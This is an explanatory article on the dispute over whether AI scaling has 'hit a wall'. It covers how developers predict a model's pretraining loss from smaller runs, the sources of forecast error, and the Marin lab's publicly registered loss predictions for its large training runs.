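# Pre-registered predictions and resolution criteria for whether AI scaling continues

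## What would it mean for AI scaling to continue or to stop?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Since at least 2022, researchers, company executives and critics have argued about whether this still works or has "hit a wall". The argument has lasted partly because the two sides rarely agree in advance on what result would settle it. Some people have tried to fix this by publishing a number and a date before anyone can know the answer, or by betting money on a written condition.

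A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

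A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is one half, the error on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69; if it is one tenth, the error is about 2.3. Averaging these errors over every token in the test text gives the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the same as guessing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model can score well on familiar text just by having memorised it.

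Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A loss figure therefore describes the raw model, not the finished system the public uses. People measure the finished system with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The nonprofit Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scores about 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores about 161. The top entry in Epoch AI's *Models* dataset, an OpenAI model from September 2026, scores 166.

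A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to training compute, model size or amount of data. Researchers fit it to models they have already trained and use it to predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. It doesn't predict how useful that model will be, and the trend may not continue.

### How the wall dispute began

The phrase comes from Gary Marcus, a scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, who published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Two of his objections have shaped the dispute since. He argued that scale had improved the wrong measure, because predicting words is not the deep comprehension that real AI would require. He also wrote that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. In addition, he cited research from DeepMind and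 elsewhere in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

The field's leaders mostly answered with jokes. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

In November 2024, news outlets published reports that supported the critic's position. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Altman had told staff in May to expect something significantly better than the last flagship, according to passages of the article quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter. A Bloomberg article, reprinted by NDTV, described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Then Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist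 and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

Marcus said that he had been right. Altman posted only "there is no wall" in reply. *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) dates the post to 14 November. An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no signs of deviation from scaling laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful. In a podcast that the Bloomberg article quoted, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. Marcus had said much the same about their status in 2022, but he and Amodei disagreed about whether the scaling laws for AI would continue to hold.

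OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a name that Fortune (2025) took as a sign of an incremental improvement.

### Slowing gains are part of the formula

Much of the November 2024 coverage treated "diminishing returns" as the bad news. Scaling laws had them from the start. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the numbers in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using the best-known early scaling law, which Kaplan and others, then at OpenAI, published in 2020. With *L* for loss, *C* for training compute and *k* for a constant, it has the form of a power law:

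*L* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. If a model has a loss of 3, ten times the compute lowers it to about 2.67, another factor of ten to 2.38, and a third to 2.12. Each step reduces the loss slightly less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute, so improvement per unit of compute falls sharply even when the scaling law holds perfectly.

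This makes the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 a misleading standard for later models. Ord estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, told TIME the figure was about 100, and that another hundredfold increase would need up to a million GPUs, the chips used for training. No known cluster had that many in 2024, so no model that year could have had a comparable increase in compute, and under the formula a smaller increase gives a smaller improvement.

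Orion may still have fallen short. Some people at OpenAI were disappointed with it even though they could know how much compute had gone into it. But outsiders could not tell from the press reports whether the model's loss was worse than predicted or whether it had only fallen short of people's hopes. Sevilla, who had talked to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, suspected the latter, since some had expected AI to be writing PhD theses already.

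A wall in the strict sense would be a loss clearly above what the scaling curve predicts for the compute actually spent. Identifying one requires having the curve before the training run.

### Four things that "scaling continues" can mean

Whether loss lands on its curve is only one of the questions people have in mind when they ask about a wall. At least four claims go under the same words:

1. Training compute keeps growing.
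2. Loss keeps falling as the formula predicts.
3. Measured capabilities keep rising.
4. The gains remain worth their cost.

Any of these can hold while another fails.

Better methods could keep raising AI capabilities even if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's estimates, as Forethought gives them, had compute growing about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested on a small scale how much better methods help when compute is fixed. They trained models on combinations of a public dataset and a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model design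 to a 3.7-fold increase. Their budget was about two million times smaller than GPT-4's, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models. Compute can also grow without satisfying critics. xAI's Grok 3 had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and Marcus still found it full of errors.

Capabilities can rise while loss hardly moves. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), concludes that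 OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) that the best ECI scores began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Newspapers were reporting at about that time that AI progress had hit a wall.

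The chart cannot show whether OpenAI's loss in those years also fell less than the formula predicted, because it plots loss against dates. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. If that is right, the formula predicted the very small fall in loss that occurred. Checking this requires the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see.

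Anthropic may have had the opposite combination in 2024, with loss on its curve and capabilities below expectations. Its spokesperson's denial concerned scaling laws, which are about loss. The Bloomberg article in NDTV concerned evaluations, and cited one person familiar with the matter who said that Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten the older version, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. The two statements can both be true because they concern different measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to saying so that December, in a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but false in a larger sense, because companies could now also scale up the computing that a finished model does while answering.

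Cost is another separate matter, and GPT-4.5 is the standard example. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, though OpenAI claimed that it had better general knowledge and followed the details of a prompt more closely. It cost 15 times as much as the company's GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. In his notes on *GPT 4.5*, Glenn Lockwood reasonably judges that the model did not justify the expense, but he also calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". That does not follow, because prices can show that an improvement is a bad buy without showing what loss the model reached.

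Ord points out, however, that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, in which case a company could sensibly pay a hundred times as much for a small drop in loss.

Finally, scaling may stop because people decide to stop it. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Under such a limit, loss would stop falling without any technical obstacle, and a carelessly worded forecast would be resolved as if scaling had hit one. Capabilities might keep rising even then. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose about half as fast at constant loss as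 they did among the best of these models overall.

### Fixing the test in advance

There are four claims and dozens of ways to measure each, so anyone who waits for the results can pick a combination that supports their view. Scientists face the same problem. A researcher who runs twenty independent comparisons on pure noise, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one, and could publish only that one. Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing the test after seeing the results, because they file the hypothesis, measure and method of analysis before collecting the data.

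OpenAI's loss chart had no pre-registered predictions to be checked against. Within days of its publication, readers offered several explanations for the steep fall in loss since early 2026. Mowshowitz took it as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating, gw attributed it to two years of delayed research arriving at once, and Ord worried that the chart's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Any of these explanations could be right, but all of them came after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

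The people closest to the evidence also have a stake in whether scaling continues. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it could not produce more powerful models, and TIME observed that a plateau would suit Sutskever, whose new company had less computing power than its rivals. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare model scaling dead, but equally foolish to trust industry leaders' forecasts, because they are biased by vested interests and the leaders are not much better informed than anyone else. Leaders probably are better informed about loss, since companies rarely publish those figures, so it is useful to have their predictions in writing beforehand.

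A registered prediction is one that its author publishes, with a date and a number, before anyone could know the result. An example is "This model, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, will have a loss between 1.80 and 1.85 on this held-out text," published before the training run ends. "Models will keep improving" does not qualify because it has no date or number. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding which outcome has occurred. Good criteria name a resolution source, which is the dataset, leaderboard, publication or judge used to decide the outcome, and state when the test is void because a condition was never met.

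Marcus made an early attempt at resolution criteria. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk's view that AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. To count, an AI would have to pass at least three of five tests, which included writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. These tests are far more definite than "human-level", but the article does not name a judge or define "competent". The tests also don't mention compute, so a system that passed them would prove that AI had advanced, but not that scale was the reason. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

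People have since tried four kinds of test. Developers predict a model's loss before they train it, which tests the formula directly. On forecasting websites, many people give probabilities for precisely worded questions about how much compute the largest training runs will use and when new models will come out. Forecasters publish the benchmark scores they expect by a given date. Critics and proponents also bet against each other in public, usually on what AI systems will be able to do.

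## How is a model's loss predicted before it is trained?

Developers predict a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that a large model usually costs too much to train twice, so its developers have to get the settings right beforehand. Their work at DeepMind produced a model called Chinchilla, and researchers still use that name for their formula and their ways of fitting it. The procedure has seven steps:

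1. Fix a training recipe.
2. Train small models with it at several compute budgets.
3. Find the best model size at each budget.
4. Fit a curve to the best losses.
5. Extend the curve to the large model's compute and read off the loss.
6. Publish that number.
7. Train the large model and measure its loss on the same held-out text.

The first five steps are ordinary planning, and the sixth turns the forecast into a registered prediction.

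### Why the recipe must stay fixed

The recipe is everything about training except its scale. It includes the model's architecture, the mix of training text, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model as it learns) and the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. Bryant and Liu (2026) stress in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fitted curve holds for only one recipe, because changing any part of the recipe can change the curve's constants. If a developer switches to cleaner data for the large run and the loss is lower than the curve predicted, the difference may be due entirely to the data.

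A fixed recipe can still vary its settings with model size. Larger models often need different learning rates, so the recipe should include a rule for choosing them. The recipe for Marin Community's openly released model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* sets the learning rate with a formula that depends on the number of training tokens.

Small differences in method can greatly change a scaling law. The laws of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) imply very different model sizes for the same compute budget. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced the disagreement to three details: how to count the compute of the model's last layer, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the optimizer separately at each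 scale.

### From small models to a curve

The same compute budget can train models of many different sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A budget of 10²⁰ FLOP can therefore train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens of text, or one with half as many parameters on twice as much text. A model that is too small can't capture what the text contains, and one that is too large is trained on too little text. Plotting loss against size at a single budget gives a U-shaped curve, with the best size at the bottom.

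Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to locate these points. From the results, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, would have produced a better model at a quarter of the size with four times as much text. DeepMind then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. The forecast from small models was correct, but it covered only which of two large models would be better, not the exact loss.

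Many laboratories find the bottom of the U by fitting a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this misplaces the best model size even when the data contain no noise, because the U is usually lopsided. On the data that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss to size and data together. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The error affects the loss forecast less, because losing 6.5% of the compute raises the loss by only about 0.003 with the numbers in the worked example below.

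Each budget now supplies one point, made up of its compute and its best loss. Through these points the developer fits the scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

*L* and *C* are again loss and training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. Some of it exists because even a perfect predictor could not know which word a writer will choose next. The remaining term, *A* × *C*^(−*b*), is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−*b*). Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also calculate that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*b*) times the compute. If *b* is 0.15, that is about 100 times the compute.

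To fit the law, a computer searches for the values of *E*, *A* and *b* that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. It usually compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counts the same at every scale.

Kaplan's 2020 law had no *E*, which implies that loss would approach zero with enough compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested how this omission affects forecasts, using Pythia, a public family of language models. A formula without *E*, fitted to the smaller models, underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.50. Across the three largest models, adding *E* cut the average error from about 22% to 5.9% in one version of the family and to 10.2% in another. Anyone who trusted the simpler formula might have taken the 12-billion-parameter model's higher-than-predicted loss as a sign that scaling had stopped working.

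Developers often use a longer version, the Chinchilla law, which has separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The *A* here is a different constant. If the developer always splits compute optimally between size and data, the longer formula reduces to the shorter one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting exponent *b* as *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). With the original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, *b* is about 0.15.

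### The GPT-4 prediction

The best-known loss prediction is the one for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term to smaller models trained by the same method, using at most "10,000x less compute". This appears to mean that each smaller model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP if the usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is right. The loss was measured on held-out data from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and reported that it matched the final loss "with high accuracy".

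A factor of 10,000 is a very long extrapolation, and the public tests described below go no further than 333. But outsiders had to take nearly all of OpenAI's prediction on trust, because OpenAI published it only together with the result. The evidence is a chart in which a dotted curve passes through GPT-4's point. The report doesn't give the predicted or actual loss as a number, and the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training compute and the details of its data. Nobody else could measure loss on the private codebase used for the test, or find out how many formulas OpenAI had tried before choosing this one.

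OpenAI had reason to forecast honestly because it used the prediction to check that its training system behaved as expected. But readers can't tell whether they would have heard about a failed prediction. The GPT-4 case shows how a developer can predict loss, but it is much weaker evidence in a public dispute over whether scaling works.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer has trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and the fit gives *E* = 1.70, a reducible loss of 0.60 at 10²² FLOP, and *b* = 0.15. The total loss at 10²² FLOP is then 2.30.

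Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.708. That leaves 0.425, so the predicted loss at 10²³ FLOP is 2.125. Another tenfold increase leaves 0.301, so the predicted loss at 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.001.

This forecast tests whether scaling continues only if rival views imply a different number. One such view is that loss stops falling after 10²³ FLOP. Another is that loss falls more slowly from that point on, with the exponent halved to 0.075.

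| After 10²³ FLOP | Reducible loss at 10²⁴ | Total loss at 10²⁴ | Band of ±1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law continues | 0.301 | 2.001 | 1.981 to 2.021 |
| The exponent halves | 0.357 | 2.057 | 2.037 to 2.078 |
| Loss stops falling | 0.425 | 2.125 | 2.104 to 2.146 |

The bands don't overlap, so a forecast reliable to within 1% can distinguish all three. A loss of 2.03 would fall between two of them and support neither, so the developer should allow for that result in advance.

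### What "within 1%" means

A 1% error is larger than it seems in this example because 1.70 of the predicted loss of 2.001 is irreducible. Any forecaster with a decent estimate of *E* would get that part right whether or not scaling continues. Someone who predicted that the last tenfold increase in compute would not reduce the loss would be off by only 6%.

The error is better compared with the part of the loss that more compute can still reduce. One percent of 2.001 is 0.02, which is about 7% of the remaining reducible loss and 16% of the fall between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1% error in loss also corresponds to a roughly 1.5-fold difference in compute, because under the same law a model reaches a loss of 2.021 with about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴.

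Percentages are also hard to compare between texts. Suppose another held-out text, perhaps very repetitive code, has an irreducible loss of 0.20 and the same reducible loss of 0.30. The same miss of 0.02 would then be a 4% error.

These conversions depend on *E*, which the developer has only estimated. If the true value were 1.80, the reducible loss would be 0.20, and a miss of 0.02 would be 10% of it. A registered prediction should therefore state its tolerance in units of loss and give the equivalent in compute as a guide.

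### Where the errors come from

Two runs with the same recipe and compute end at different losses because training begins from random values, which are set by a number called the seed. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. They found that changing the seed could move the loss by up to about 4%, and that the laws' predictions were typically off by about 4% at best. If that held everywhere, a band of ±1% would be far too narrow.

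However, their collection mixed many older model families, and newer sets of runs that use a single careful recipe seem to be much less noisy. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs from Marin to predict the loss of larger ones. At 10²¹ FLOP, where Marin had trained with three seeds, the average error was 0.005. An error that small would be almost impossible if changing the seed alone changed the loss by several percent.

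Poor tuning is a more dangerous source of error because it can bias the forecast in one direction. Lourie and colleagues trained very small models, starting at 4 million parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and other settings. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations at each scale, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, with the share of combinations that came close to the best loss rising from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will therefore tend to get losses that are too high, especially for the smallest models. That makes the curve too steep and the forecast loss for the large model too low, so scaling can appear to stall even when nothing is wrong with the large model.

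Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, tried to remove the need for perfect tuning. They trained a language model on records of more than 3,000 training runs to predict loss from the full list of settings. Its errors were 20% to 40% lower than those of the Chinchilla law, including on runs with up to ten times more compute than any in its training data. But when *Meta Models* applied the released predictor to Marin's larger runs, its average error was 0.204, against 0.149 for a plain Chinchilla fit and 0.009 for a predictor trained on Marin's own small runs.

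Even that best predictor became less accurate the further it extrapolated. Its error was 0.006 at 10²² FLOP and 0.032 at 10²³ FLOP, the latter being 333 times the compute of the largest run in its fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) explains much of the problem. Several different curves can fit the same small models almost equally well and then diverge at larger compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei made a standard fit to each of four published sets of runs, then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Even the smallest of these differences is larger than the tenfold step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example.

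Some of this ambiguity arises because fitting software stops before finding the best fit, and better software can remove that part. But on a synthetic dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Lourie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated their fit with fresh samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, mainly because the estimates of *E* varied widely.

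These are the extremes among acceptable curves, and an ordinary fit can be far more accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle-collision data and then trained five more, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The biggest prediction error was 0.66%. This is closer to a real prediction than most tests of scaling laws, in which researchers leave some finished runs out of the fit but can still see their results while deciding which formula to publish.

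The choice of formula greatly affects prediction error, even among formulas that include *E*. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's, and reports an average error of 0.60% on 112 high-compute runs held out of the fit. The Chinchilla law's error on the same runs was 3.9 times as large, or about 2.3%. In the worked example, a 2.3% error is a loss difference of 0.047, almost as large as the difference between the losses predicted by a law that continues and one whose exponent halves.

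The standard formulas assume that a model is trained on each piece of text once. Developers who run short of text may train on it several times, but repeated text improves a model less than new text does. Bryant and Liu count the unique data separately from the total used in training, and add a term for overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training data and predicts new data less well. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons with earlier formulas.

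Loss forecasts are still rough for models that train on the same data many times. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger, some of which were trained on their data 64 times over. The typical error was about 8%. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much more data to collect. It is not accurate enough to settle a dispute about whether scaling has stopped, because in the worked example the loss after a complete halt to progress differs from the loss under normal scaling by only 6%.

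### Setting the tolerance band

The developer should not simply use the fit's confidence interval as the band, because it can be too narrow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) calculated that intervals as narrow as those Hoffmann and colleagues published would have required more than 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. Their refit of the data also gave a higher irreducible loss.

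A better method is to test the forecast on models that already exist. Zhao and Ren recommend checking the curve against small models kept out of the fit and repeating runs with different seeds. The test should extrapolate by the same factor as the real prediction. In the worked example, the developer wants to go from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of 100, and so should first use only the models up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the ones at 10²². The error will reflect the combined effects of seed, tuning and formula. Repeating the test with several seeds and more than one formula shows whether a good result was luck.

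As a second check, Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all the curves that fit almost equally well, instead of one curve's prediction. The wider of the two resulting bands is safer, but it covers only the errors that the small models can reveal. A change of data or a fault in the large run could still push the loss outside it.

The band then has to be narrow enough to exclude the rival predictions. With the numbers above, the bands for continued scaling and a halved exponent begin to overlap at about ±1.4%, and those for continued scaling and a complete wall at about ±3%. If the rehearsal misses by 2%, the developer can still test for a wall but not for a slowdown. Detecting a slowdown would take more small models, or larger ones that shorten the extrapolation. Declaring a narrower band without these would make ordinary errors look like evidence against scaling.

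Suppose instead that the rehearsal prediction is off by 0.012, and that predictions from the curves that fit almost equally well vary by 0.018 in each direction. The developer could then reasonably publish a predicted loss of 2.001 ± 0.020 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would also name the recipe and the held-out text, and state that a loss difference of 0.020 corresponds to about a 1.5-fold difference in compute.

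## How accurate have publicly registered loss predictions been?

The fullest public record comes from Marin, an open AI laboratory that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Three of its large training runs ended within 1% of the predicted loss. A fourth run, more than 20 times larger, finished on 5 November 2026, but no comparison of its final loss with the registered forecast was publicly known by early December.

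### What outsiders can check

Marin works in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), researchers start each experiment by opening an issue, a public discussion page where they state their goal and hypothesis. They then submit the settings as code, which outsiders can review. Once training starts, anyone can watch the loss curve on Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking service. Failed experiments and changes of plan stay on the record.

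This answers most of the objections to OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. GitHub dates every comment and keeps its edit history, so readers can see whether the number came before the result. They can also redo the forecast, because Marin released, for its first scaling suite, the trained models, the data behind every figure and the code that rebuilds the training text. Anyone with enough hardware can measure a released model's loss. The team could still try several formulas and register only its favorite, but outsiders can fit the other formulas and see how much the forecasts differ.

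BigScience trained a model in public before Marin did, publishing its logs in 2022 while it trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Marin also posts a predicted loss before training, which can then be compared with the actual loss curve.

### The four runs

Three of the four models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their training compute therefore depends mainly on their active parameters, the ones that process a given token, and much less on their total size. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the team's short summaries of the runs.

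| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Extrapolation | Registered number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 10²³ | 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | about 300-fold | – | within 0.2% |
| 129B | about 10²³ | 129 billion (16 billion active) | 1 trillion | – | 2.252 | within 1% |
| Snowball | about 1.2 × 10²³ | 67 billion (2 billion active) | 10 trillion | – | – | within 1% |
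| 535B | about 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion | about 300-fold | in a comment on GitHub issue 8435 | no comparison known |

Marin announced Delphi, the suite that supplied the small runs for *Meta Models*, in May 2026 under the title *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. One recipe turns any compute budget into a full set of training settings, and the team used it at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest model has 24.96 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model's documentation. The team had forecast this model's final loss from runs with about a 300th of the compute.

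Delphi's error of 0.2% is small, at most 0.005 on a loss between 2 and 2.5. The best predictor in *Meta Models* missed by more than six times as much at the same compute. Some of Delphi's accuracy may have been luck, since equally good fits can diverge widely when extrapolated this far, and one accurate prediction isn't enough to tell how much.

The next forecast was for a new architecture. In spring 2026, Marin launched a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters and registered a predicted loss of 2.252, according to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). The website that republished Liang's post adds that the final loss was lower than predicted, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that it was within 1% of the prediction. Together, these reports put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25. That is a good result, but the 1%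 margin is five times Delphi's error.

Snowball was a harder case in one respect, because it trained on about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, whereas Delphi's largest model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the best use of its compute. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run afterwards. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes many compromises in Snowball's design, some to suit the available chips and some to keep such a long run stable. Before the run ended, the team also changed the data mixture and lengthened the context (the amount of text the model can take into account at once). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball still finished within 1% of its target, with no sudden jumps in loss.

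The method has worked for three quite different models, but each used about 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly a third of what GPT-3 used in 2020, if Ord's ratio and the usual GPT-4 estimate are right. No prominent critic in 2026 claims that scaling fails below the level of GPT-3, so the three results provide little evidence about whether scaling will hit a wall. They are evidence that a careful team can forecast loss, which any later test for a wall would depend on.

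### The 535B run

The fourth run would be more informative because it goes well beyond GPT-3. Marin started it in mid-August 2026, after training four smaller models with the same design, from 1.6 billion parameters (61 million active) to 27.7 billion (1.2 billion active). This "scaling ladder" took about 1% of the final run's compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a prediction of the finished model's score on Paloma, a public collection of texts for measuring loss, and linked to the GitHub comment containing the number.

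On 3 September, about two weeks into a run of roughly eleven weeks, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions" and described it as almost boring. This was a progress report, written before most of the changes and most of the extrapolation risk. Pretraining finished on 5 November. Open Athena had expected it to end on 1 December, so the comparison could still be published before or soon after then.

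Liang's announcement said the run would use 18.75 trillion tokens, while the GitHub issue gave 18 trillion, the figure Dial reports for the finished run. Under the formula in the worked example, training on 4% less text would raise the loss by only about 0.002. That difference wouldn't matter to a forecast with a 1% margin, but it is almost half the margin of a forecast as accurate as Delphi's.

### Changes during the run

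A registered forecast applies to a particular training recipe, and Marin changed its recipe during the 535B run. Dial marks five changes on a chart of the run's training loss: a new method for moving tokens between chips, two changes to the data mixture, and two extensions of the context length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000.

Even the first of these can affect the loss, though it sounds like an implementation detail. Different chips hold different experts, and under the original method each expert could take only a fixed number of tokens. When too many tokens were assigned to the same expert, the excess assignments were dropped and those tokens skipped that expert. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that this happened to 3.4% of assignments. The share would probably have become much higher later in the run, because in earlier Marin experiments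 it rose from about 7% to about 40% when the context grew from 4,000 tokens to 65,000. If the replacement method dropped fewer assignments, the model reached a slightly lower loss than it would have with the same compute under the original method.

A longer context can also lower the measured loss, because the model can use more preceding text to predict each token. The size of this effect on Paloma depends on the length of the test passages, which forecasters also have to specify.

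The data mixture matters most. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so adding code to the training data lowers the training loss even if the model is no better. Dial says this is why Snowball's training loss isn't comparable with the 129B model's. A forecast on Paloma avoids this problem because the test texts stay the same, but a change of mixture can still move the score in either direction, since a model does better on Paloma if its training data resemble Paloma's texts.

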